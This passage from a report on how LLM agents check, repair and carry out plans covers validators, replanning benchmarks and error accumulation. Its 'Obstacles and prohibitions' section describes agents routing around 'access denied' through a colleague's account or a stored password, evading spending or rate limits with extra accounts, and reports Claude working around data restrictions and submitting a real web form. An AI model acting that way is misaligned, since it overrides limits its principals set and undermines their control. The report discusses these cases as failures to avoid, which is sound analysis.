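| 3. Copy | The old server holds the data; a backup exists; the new server is ready | Yes | The new server holds a copy | 15 min |
| 4. Switch | The copy is verified | No | Nothing, because the check stops here | 15 min |

The checker should stop at the switch, the first bad step, because the remaining steps would start from a state that the plan cannot properly reach. If it allowed the switch and carried on, the final state would meet the goal, so a check of only the goal and the 30-minute limit would pass this plan. If copying took 22 minutes, that check would pass the faulty order, which needs 24 minutes of downtime, and reject the sound one, which needs 32.

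In the sound order, the checker can approve the first five steps but has to hold the sixth, the deletion, until the client confirms.

Researchers usually check plans with a program. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses one that first tests whether every line a model wrote is a properly formed action, then whether the preconditions hold and the plan reaches the goal. The plan is invalid if any test fails. Several studies below use VAL, a validator from 2004 that also reports the first failing step and the condition that failed.

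### Four kinds of checker

The agent's own model can check the plan, and so can a second model, a validator or a person.

| Checker | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | Missing or misplaced steps | Its own misreadings of the task | The rules, and an instruction to track the state |
| A second model | Missing or misplaced steps, and some of the first model's misreadings | Errors that both models make | The rules and another model |
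| A validator | Every violation of the rules in its files | Rules the files omit, and false facts about the initial state | Formal actions, initial state and goal |
| A person | Unwritten wishes, or a goal that is itself wrong | Details of long plans | Time and knowledge of the job |

Language models did badly in early tests of checking their own plans. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and revise them in response to criticism, up to 15 times. It solved 40 problems without criticism, 55 with its own criticism and 88 with criticism from the plan validator VAL. GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 plans that were still invalid after self-criticism.

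The same group then found that self-criticism could make answers worse. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), it lowered GPT-4's success from 16% to 2% at colouring graphs, from 5% to 3% at an arithmetic puzzle, and from 4% to 0% at Blocksworld with disguised names. Success rose only on ordinary Blocksworld. When tested as a checker of graph colourings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct ones, so in the full system it often discarded a good answer and went on to a worse one. An external checker that made no such mistakes raised success on all four tasks.

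The content of the criticism mattered surprisingly little. Stechly and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times without feedback, stopping when the external checker accepted an answer. That solved 72% of the Blocksworld problems and 44% of the graph colourings. Much of the gain came from having many attempts and a reliable way of knowing when to stop. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) therefore recommended that models propose plans and external programs certify them.

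Later work got better results by telling the model how to check a plan. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) used models from 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. They prompted the model to look up each action's preconditions, test them, apply the action and write out the resulting state, as a validator does. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, success rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model made each check five times and took a majority vote. With feedback from a perfect validator, success was 91.5%.

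In a further experiment by Bohnet and colleagues, the full instructions raised success on problems with up to seven blocks from about 56% to 79.5%. A shorter prompt, which only asked the model to reason about the plan and give a verdict, raised success to just 57.5%. With the shorter prompt, the model approved plans sooner, so the number of model calls for 1,000 problems fell from about 6,100 to 3,400. Even with the full instructions, the model's most common error was accepting an invalid plan.

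Newer models can check small plans very accurately. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could judge the validity of plans from the PlanBench test. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o. The models also translated each plan into a formal description for a verification program. GPT-5 did slightly worse with this method. The program could not parse 6.9% of its translations, and the verdicts on the rest were 95.9% accurate. As with translated planning problems, the reliability of the formal check depended on the quality of the model's description.

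In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the faults in plans for household robots (its recall), and 93% of the faults it reported were real (its precision). DeepSeek-R1 raised no false alarms but found only 68% of the faults. Repeated rounds of criticism and revision increased o4-mini's recall to between 88% and 90%.

People are not a perfect standard either. Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge whether 100 runs in simulated households had followed the agent's declared plan. Their agreement ranged from 0.19 to 0.42, depending on the model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging whether a run followed a loosely worded plan is harder than testing stated preconditions, but the low agreement suggests that a person reading a long list of steps is a poor substitute for a validator. People are more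 useful for questions the rules don't answer, such as whether the client's staff will be working during the downtime.

### Why acting should not be harder

An agent that acts through tools can inspect the state as it goes, so it might do better than a model that writes its whole plan without that feedback. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*.

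The evaluation used 50 tasks in five domains, and ten of the tasks were impossible. Three domains are standard puzzles about stacking blocks, carrying balls and delivering packages. The two new ones involve moving traffic between servers and assigning patients to hospital beds. The models received a description in plain English, while a hidden PDDL file defined the allowed actions. The plan validator VAL checked every action against that file.

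The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. In one setting, each model wrote a complete plan in advance, using six prompting strategies that ranged from a plain request to a search over partial plans. In the other, it acted through tools in three agent designs:

- ReAct alternates between a line of reasoning and a tool call.
- Reflexion adds written lessons after badly formed calls.
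- Critic has the same model review each action before it runs.

An episode ended immediately if the model attempted an action whose preconditions did not hold. Each model tried all nine methods once on every task, for a total of 1,800 episodes. The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Plan in advance, plain request | Plan in advance, best strategy | Acting, best design |
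|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

The best agent design did worse than the plain request for all four models. Elaborate methods did not reliably help in either setting. Searching over partial plans used about 22 times as many tokens as the plain request and lowered success for three of the models. Asking GPT-4o to reason before planning gave the best result, 77.5%, but with only 40 tasks and so many comparisons, that gain could be due to chance.

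The researchers prove that the environment cannot make acting harder than planning in advance. An agent can begin with four calls that retrieve the task, the objects, the rules and the current state. It then knows everything the advance planner knows, so it can write the same plan privately, carry it out one action at a time and submit the result. Each action has one certain outcome and nothing else changes the state, so a plan that is valid on paper also works in the simulator. The agent also has enough calls, since it may make 30 when the shortest plan has ten steps, and this method needs 15. If an agent does worse than the advance planner, the cause must be its design or its choices.

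### Looking before acting

Only 7.3% of the agents' actions in the study came after a fresh query of the state. In 58% of the episodes in which an agent acted at all, it never made such a query, although it had been advised to do so when unsure. About two thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks ended with a forbidden action.

One server task shows how checking the state can prevent a failed run. The agent has to move all the traffic to one server and switch off the other. If it tries to switch off the second server before moving the traffic, VAL reports that the server's load must be 0 but is 1, and the run ends. GPT-4o, running as a ReAct agent, solved this task by querying the state once, moving the traffic in three actions and then switching off the server.

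*Before Agents Decide* (2026) applies an older distinction from psychology to such queries. An epistemic action improves the basis for a choice, as when someone turns a whole Rubik's Cube to see its hidden faces, while a pragmatic action advances the task. A greedy agent tends to neglect epistemic actions because they don't bring it closer to its goal.

But the lack of queries can't fully explain the failures, because the models that planned in advance never queried the state either and did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents probably committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan, relying on beliefs about the state that they rarely checked. Having the same model review each action as a critic didn't fix this. The critic saw only what the agent had seen and could not query the state. With the critic, forbidden actions ended 66% of episodes on solvable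 tasks, compared with 67% for ReAct, and the critic's rejections used up so many calls that another 15% ran out of budget.

The 78% and 40% figures don't show what a model of December 2026 can do. The four models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers deliberately chose models without training in long reasoning. On the harder planning tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved about ten times as many as GPT-4.1.

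Agents may still act too early even though their scores have improved, but the evidence is mixed. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), frontier models exploring a map did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then moved, although some gathered far more information than others. *From Evidence to Action* (October 2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness. Agents usually carried out a task reliably once they had established the necessary facts, but they often investigated too little or acted too soon. Some acted on information that was relevant but did not decisively support the action. GPT-5.5 made the same mistake in the university dismissal task.

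The other objection is that ending an episode at one forbidden action is harsh. Many real systems would return an error instead of switching off a busy server, and the agent could then try something else. The rule removes the main advantage of acting, the chance to learn from an error, and the researchers accept that a milder rule would help the agents. It does not directly favour advance planning, though, because a written plan with one forbidden action also fails. The strict rule better models actions that take effect and do harm, such as deleting the only good copy of a file.

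For those actions, the researchers recommend a validator between the agent and its tools. It would block a forbidden action and tell the agent which condition failed, so the agent would get an error message instead of making a fatal mistake. Nobody has yet shown how well these agents would recover. The validator also needs accurate information about the current state, so the harness should query the real system just before any permanent step rather than rely on the agent to do so.

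### When no plan exists

Each of the ten impossible tasks was a solvable task with a small change. In one, the researchers removed the only truck in the city where a package had to go. In another, the goal was a tower whose blocks would have to rest on one another in a circle. The systems could answer that no plan existed, but they did so in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). Models planning in advance gave 22 of these correct answers, 13 of them on a single task in which a robot could never pick anything up. The agents mostly tried to act anyway, and about nine in ten of the episodes they got wrong ended with a forbidden action.

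The systems wrongly reported that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks, so they were not trading off failures to recognize unsolvable tasks against giving up too easily. A system that almost never reports that no plan exists will look fine on any test that contains only solvable tasks.

Newer models have done better on a different test. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made 400 tasks impossible in four ways and used a language model to judge the answers. The table shows how often each model refused to plan, in percent.

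| Model | Contradictory demands | Missing information | Necessary tool removed | Image unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |

GPT-4o, which appears in both studies, refused in 53% of these cases on average but recognised only 14 of 90 impossible tasks (16%) in the formal-semantics study. The newer test is therefore much easier, and GPT-5's average of 71% doesn't show that the model would notice a missing truck. A contradiction is often visible in the request itself, but seeing that a missing truck matters requires working out how the package would travel.

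An agent that recognises an impossible goal helps little if it only reports failure. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) also compute the smallest sets of goals that cannot be met together and the smallest sets that the user could give up to make a plan possible. In their example, a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match conflict because both happen in the evening, while shopping conflicts with neither. Dropping either dinner or the match makes a plan possible.

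If the database takes 22 minutes to copy, verifying it before the switch would push the downtime past the 30-minute limit. The agent should tell the client that the job needs 32 minutes of downtime, or that copying most of the data in advance could keep it within 30, and should not skip the verification without saying so. It should also report whether it has changed anything yet, since the client may prefer to cancel.

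Large problems have too many conflicts to list. Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 people to plan a family afternoon with 19 goals. The goals had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal ways to resolve them. One group could ask a language model about the conflicts in ordinary words, and the other chose from fixed questions. On this one problem, people found the conversation more helpful, but the two groups' plans were about equally good, averaging 20.8 and 20.5 out of 27.

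An alternative is to name a step that every plan would have to include. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) looks for such steps, though it describes how to explain impossible problems as a question that is still largely open. In the delivery task, every plan has to put the package on a truck in the destination city, but there is no truck there. Knowing this, the client can send a truck, which is easier than reconsidering the goal.

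The agent also has to distinguish between proving that no plan exists, for example by a complete search, and failing to find one. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that any system that never answers wrongly, and that people can trust never to do so, must answer "don't know" to some impossible planning problem, even though a short proof of its impossibility exists. An agent that can't tell whether a plan exists should report that it found none, and what it tried, so that the client can decide whether to keep looking.

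## Revising the plan when a step fails

A validator can only check a plan against the information the agent has at the time. Before the agent finishes the plan, a train may sell out, a disk may fill up or the client may add a requirement. The damage from such a change depends on how firmly the agent has committed to its planned steps and whether it detects the change.

### How much of the plan to commit to

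An agent can commit to a whole plan and carry it out to the end, or it can keep no plan and choose each step after seeing the last result. Between these extremes, it can plan well ahead, carry out only the next few steps, look at the result and plan again. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning because the end of the planned stretch moves forward as the agent does. FLARE, the lookahead method from an earlier section, works this way, committing to one step at a time.

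Committing to the whole plan works well in stable situations, such as a nightly backup of a server that nobody else changes. A person can approve the full sequence once, and faults are easy to trace because every run is the same. Choosing each step during the run would only add computation and chances for error.

Choosing each step only after seeing the result of the last one suits uncertain situations where mistakes are easy to undo. Someone looking for the cause of a slow website can't list the steps in advance, because each measurement determines where to look next. But without a plan, the agent may overlook later consequences and buy a cheap flight that lands after the last train has left.

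Many delegated jobs need a complete plan that the agent can revise along the way. For the weekend in Nanjing, the agent needs a full itinerary to know that 3,000 yuan is enough, but seats and prices change while it is booking. How often it should replan depends on how much computation planning takes. In a job of 40 steps, an agent that replans after every step plans 40 times, and one that replans every five steps plans eight times. If the second agent also checks the results only every five steps, a surprise can go unnoticed for four more steps. Comparing a result with the plan's prediction takes much less computation than planning, so the agent can compare after every step and replan when the two differ. It should still replan occasionally when everything matches, because these comparisons won't show that a cheaper train has become available.

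An agent should take the reversible steps in a plan first, then check live data to confirm that the rest of the plan still works, and only then take a step it can't undo. For example, an agent that buys non-refundable train tickets to Nanjing and then finds the hotel full may lose 402 yuan. Reserving rooms with free cancellation first would avoid that loss, and the agent could cancel them at no charge if the train turned out to be full.

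Sometimes a step that can't be undone commits the agent to the next one. If a booking site requires the customer to cancel her old tickets before buying new ones, she has no tickets in between. The agent should confirm the new seats and their price before it cancels anything, then cancel and rebook without stopping to reconsider.

### Repairing the database move

Suppose the agent moving the client's database has backed it up, prepared the new server and copied the data. When it verifies the copy, it finds only 41 of the 42 tables, because the new server's disk filled up. Copying took 15 minutes and verifying took 8, so it has used 23 of its 30 minutes of permitted downtime.

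The agent first has to notice that the result doesn't match the plan. The plan called for a verified copy, but the check shows that a table is missing. An agent that recorded only "verification done" would switch the users over anyway.

Next, the agent needs to know which later steps the failure affects and how far back it has to go. It can work this out from the end of the plan with a rule for what each remaining part needs:

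needed before an action = (needed after it ∖ facts the action makes true) ∪ its preconditions

| To resume from | What must be true now | Is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old data | Users work on the new server; the client has confirmed | No |
| Switch | The copy is verified | No |
| Verify | Both servers hold the data | No, one table is missing |
| Copy | The old server holds the data; a backup exists; the new server is ready | No, its disk is too small |
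| Prepare server | The old server holds the data; a backup exists | Yes |

The lower rows omit the client's confirmation because it comes after the switch. The table shows that the fault lies two steps before the one that failed. Preparing the server seemed to work, but the server was never ready, so an agent that only repeated the copy would fill the disk again.

The agent then keeps what is still valid, which is the original data, the backup and the 41 good tables. Copying and verifying everything again would take another 23 minutes and exceed the limit. If the agent tracks each table separately, it can enlarge the disk in 2 minutes, copy the missing table in 1, verify it in 1 and switch in 2, which brings the total downtime to 29 minutes. The agent has to check the repaired plan against every constraint, including those unrelated to the failure, because a repair can fix a precondition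 but break the time limit.

The plan has only one minute to spare, so the agent should also decide in advance when to give up. If the missing table isn't verified by minute 28, the latest the switch can start, the agent should let users write to the old server again and ask the client for another period of downtime. Once users start writing, the agent can no longer count on the 41 copied tables being up to date, so how much finished work it can keep depends on which repair it chooses.

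The client has already approved most of the plan, so if the agent repairs it instead of starting again, they only have to review the changes. But the repaired plan may be worse than a new one. If the train home from Nanjing is cancelled, the agent could keep the itinerary and book an expensive late train, when moving the birthday dinner to lunchtime would allow a cheap early one. For an expensive change, it is worth producing both a repaired plan and a new one and comparing them.

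### PlanBench-XL: when tools stop working

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether agents can find another route when a tool fails. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, but the agent never sees the full list. It searches for tools by describing the information it has, the information it wants, or both, and each search returns up to 30 tools. For example, an agent that knows a customer's name and needs the status of a refund may first have to find a tool that turns the name into an order number. The shortest solutions take five to nine calls, and the agent has 100 turns. The answers are invented values that the agent cannot guess.

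In some runs, the researchers blocked tools that the agent needed. A search then returned one of three kinds of replacement:

- **Explicit error.** The tool returns a message such as "endpoint unavailable".
- **Silent wrong output.** The tool appears to work but returns a useless value. In the paper's example, the refund status is "tuna".
- **Misleading substitute.** The tool does something related, such as giving the status of the order instead of the refund.

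At least one route to the answer always stayed open. GPT-5.4 answered 51.90% of the tasks correctly without blocks, about 30% when only one route was left, and 11.36% when that route was the longest one. Some of this last drop may come from the extra steps rather than from difficulty abandoning the short route, since agents also did worse on longer tasks when nothing was blocked.

Silent failures lowered accuracy more than explicit errors or misleading substitutes did for every model in the comparison. An error message shows the agent that a call failed, and no agent used one as an input to a later call. After a silent failure, agents passed the wrong value to a later call in 42.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%. The later calls can look normal, so the agent keeps using the wrong value and has no reason to start a repair. Misleading substitutes made up at most 3% of the replacement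 tools that agents called. Even after explicit errors, agents sometimes kept searching for tools that would use the output the failed call should have produced.

A short program that checks each refund status against a list of permitted values would catch "tuna", but not "pending" when the shop has already paid the refund. To catch the second error, the agent needs an independent source, such as the payment record. Checking every value twice would take a lot of extra work, so it makes sense to do this only for values that many later steps rely on or that a permanent action depends on.

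In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures without blocks, the agent made some progress, took an unhelpful step and never made progress again. Across the four models whose failures Liu and colleagues analysed, the agent recovered before failing in only 3.0% of failures. They conclude that agents rarely recover, but they counted only failed runs. This leaves out every agent that recovered and then got the answer right, so the true recovery rate could be much higher.

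In failed runs without blocks, 78.0% of the unhelpful calls came after the agent had found a tool that would have moved the task forward. It tended to pick tools from its latest searches instead. A harness could help by keeping a list of the useful tools found so far and showing it to the model whenever a call fails.

The models also failed in different ways. In 77.3% of its failures without blocks, GPT-5.4 reported that it could not find the answer, although its instructions said every task was solvable. Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong value in 81.7% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without result in 90.8%. All of these failures count equally in the accuracy score, but a customer is better off with no answer than with a false refund status.

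Encouraging agents to persist helped little. Whenever an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points, even though the message revealed that the answer was wrong.

### AdaPlanBench: constraints that appear along the way

A plan can also fail because the agent learns of a new constraint. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with 307 household tasks, such as removing the wrinkles from a suit. Each task has hidden constraints from the world ("there is no iron at home") and from the user (a worry about tools that produce high heat). At the main difficulty level, a task has on average about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints. The agent proposes a plan in words, a simulated user reveals only the constraints that this plan violates, and the agent tries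 again.

The attempt fails if the agent runs out of turns or goes two consecutive turns without violating a new constraint, which usually means it is repeating a known mistake. To succeed, the final plan must satisfy every constraint and score at least 4 out of 5 from language-model judges on each of four criteria: available tools, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. The table gives the results in percent.

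| Model | Plan met every constraint | Plan also passed on quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.0 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7 | 29.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied the constraints best, but about 62% of the plans that satisfied them failed on quality. Across all models, the main weaknesses were effectiveness (average score 3.7) and physical plausibility (4.1). For example, an agent that no longer has an iron, steamer or hair dryer might suggest smoothing the suit by hand, which satisfies the constraints but doesn't remove the wrinkles.

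Forgetting explains only some of the failures. When Liu and colleagues added a list of all known constraints to every turn, more plans satisfied the constraints, but accuracy rose by less than 3% for three of the four models tested. In another experiment, they told the models which quality criteria a failed plan had missed and let them revise it. Accuracy rose by about 10%, but the share of plans that met every constraint fell by roughly 20% for two proprietary models and 40% for two open ones, because the models broke rules they had previously followed while fixing the missed criteria. As with the database, the whole plan needs checking after every repair.

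User constraints caused more trouble than world constraints, probably in part because a single preference can rule out many actions. If there is no iron, the agent can still use a steamer, but if the user objects to high heat, it can use neither.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also ran into the most constraints per turn. The researchers think the better models may propose more varied plans after each rejection. This is a good way to learn as long as the plans aren't carried out, and here a violation only uses up a turn. An agent that discovered a client's objections by acting would do real damage. The benchmark also gives no information to an agent that asks about preferences in advance, which would often be the better approach in someone's home.

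### Fast progress in unfamiliar environments

Newer models have improved very quickly at adapting to situations they have never seen. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then plan a route to the goal and revise that plan as it learns more. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that frontier models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

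An agent can hardly revise a plan well if it has lost track of what it tried and why. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a setup that also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings on.

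GPT-6 Astra also did better when it thought more before acting. On the standard setup, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost less, $26,098 compared with $48,090, because the model needed fewer actions. According to ARC Prize, it turned each game's mechanics into compact logical rules, which it used to track the state and plan its moves. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person.

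The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, was impressed by these rules. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he writes that nobody knows how robust the ability is and that he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

In both ARC-AGI-3 and delegated work, an agent has to look for missing information, predict what its actions will do and change its plan when it turns out to be wrong. But the games wait while the agent thinks, whereas a train it plans to book may sell out. Each game also has a built-in goal that the agent can discover by playing, while in delegated work it may have to ask the client what they want. A wrong move in a game harms nobody, and no client has set a budget or refused permission. The scores are strong evidence that recent models can find another route, but they provide little evidence about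 whether a model recognises when it shouldn't look for one.

### Obstacles and prohibitions

If a museum's website is down, the agent should look for the opening hours somewhere else. The outage is only an obstacle, and nobody minds if the agent gets the same information by another route. If the site asks for a password that the customer hasn't given the agent, the agent should treat this as a prohibition and not look for another way to get the same result, because someone with the authority to decide doesn't want the agent to have it.

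A replanning program treats a prohibition like any other failure unless someone represents the two differently. After an "access denied" message, an ordinary planner removes the failed action and searches for the next best route to the goal, which might use a colleague's account or a password in an old file. To represent the prohibition, the harness has to rule out the result, such as opening data that the agent's own account may not read, not just the failed action.

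Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude making this kind of mistake. In some cases it worked around restrictions on data, and in others it submitted a form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely.

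The benchmarks in this section also reward persistence. Every task in *PlanBench-XL* has a solution, so an agent that gives up always fails. GPT-5.4's tendency to give up counts against it there, but it would be the right response if a shop had withdrawn a tool on purpose. *AdaPlanBench* includes things the user doesn't want, but it also assumes that an acceptable plan exists, so neither benchmark tests whether an agent stops when it should.

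Sometimes the error message shows whether the agent has hit a fault or a limit that someone set. Error 503 means a web server is temporarily unavailable, so the agent can wait or use another public source. Error 403 means the server refuses the request. Error 429 means the agent has sent too many requests, and it should slow down, not spread them over several accounts. When the message is unclear, the agent can consider whether the person who set the limit would object to the new route. If the route needs access, money or authority that the principal hasn't given, the agent should ask.

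An agent that asks about every obstacle isn't much use, so it helps to agree on some fallbacks in advance. Before the database move, the client could allow the agent to spend up to 20 euros on a larger disk. If the disk fills up, the agent can then enlarge it within that limit without asking. But if enlarging the disk would cost 50 euros, the agent may not open a second hosting account to get around the limit, or make room by deleting data the client wants to keep.

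In that case, the agent has to stop and contact the client. Users cannot write to the database, and the downtime would pass 30 minutes while the client reads the message, so the agent should first let users work on the old server again. It should then tell the client why the move failed and what a larger disk would cost.

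## Keeping to the plan over many steps

An agent can have a valid plan and still fail by carrying out a step wrongly. For example, it might lose count while copying the client's 42 tables and skip table 18. A benchmark that scores only the final result can't separate execution errors like this from planning errors.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the job. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. To find the length at which this chance falls to one half, set pⁿ = 1/2 and take logarithms:

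n = ln(1/2) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

The approximation works when p is close to 1. The same calculation for a 90% chance of success gives much shorter jobs.

| Accuracy per step | Steps for a 50% chance of success | Steps for a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

The length of job an agent can complete depends on its error rate per step, 1 − p. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors out of ten, so the agent can do a job ten times as long. A half-point gain also adds far more steps when accuracy is already high. Going from 90% to 90.5% raises the length the agent has an even chance of completing from 6.6 steps to 6.9, while going from 99% to 99.5% raises it from 69 to 138.

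### Testing execution alone

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests with short tasks can make progress seem to slow down while the jobs that models can finish are still getting much longer. They also designed a task that tests only execution. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one or more words, and the model adds their numbers to a running total. In the prompt's example, the first turn names "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the total is 57. The next turn names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), and the total falls to −39. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary holds all the necessary knowledge, so a wrong total has to be an error of execution.

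The researchers first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns, which means its average accuracy per turn was at most about 95.5%. At a steady 99%, a mistake would have become more likely than not only after 69 turns. The models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly when they did each task separately, but they made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping track of a total.

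Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which the formula doesn't allow for. This could have been because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so they tend to follow errors with more errors.

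Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because training taught them to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern, or because their reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context. Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. The measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to a wrong total, so a model without self-conditioning can still end with the wrong sum.

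In another test, the researchers gave the models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. The table gives the results for four models that reasoned first. Its last column shows the constant accuracy per step that would produce each length under the formula.

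| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5's implied accuracy is only about 0.04 percentage points higher than Claude 4 Sonnet's, but its list is five times as long. All four models date from 2025. In practice, an agent should use a program to add up a list of numbers.

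Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, as when an agent kept repeating a mistake. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test, since an agent may repeat an action because it can't find a better one.

### Does the error rate stay the same?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant error rate explained the results of real agents well. The data came from METR, a research organisation that compares agents' success on tasks with the time people need for them. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person, its success rate has a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

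In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had used a formula in which the failure rate can change during a task:

chance of success = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent completes 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon, compared with 6% under a constant rate. But it completes only 84% of tasks a tenth as long as its horizon, compared with 93%.

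METR's data can't show whether an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second, because the long tasks and the short ones are different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average failure rate at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, 82% of the runs on easy tasks are still going but only 12% of those on hard ones, so the average failure rate among the remaining runs falls to 2.2%, even though the rate for each task hasn't changed.

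*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point. With a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks, a measured k of 0.6 could come from any true k of 0.6 or higher, including values above 1, where the failure rate rises during a task.

Zhao also tested the same steps inside tasks of different lengths. Each step multiplies the previous value by a number from one list and adds a number from another. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B got all 24 steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them right in 573 of 800. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. Longer lists in the prompt caused most of the loss for Qwen and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b, although Qwen's prompt grew by only 144 tokens. For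 at least some of the problems, errors were also more frequent in the second half of the task than in the first.

An agent's accuracy in a short trial may therefore be higher than its accuracy on the same steps in a long job. Zhao tested only arithmetic, so the size of the difference is unknown for agents that use tools.

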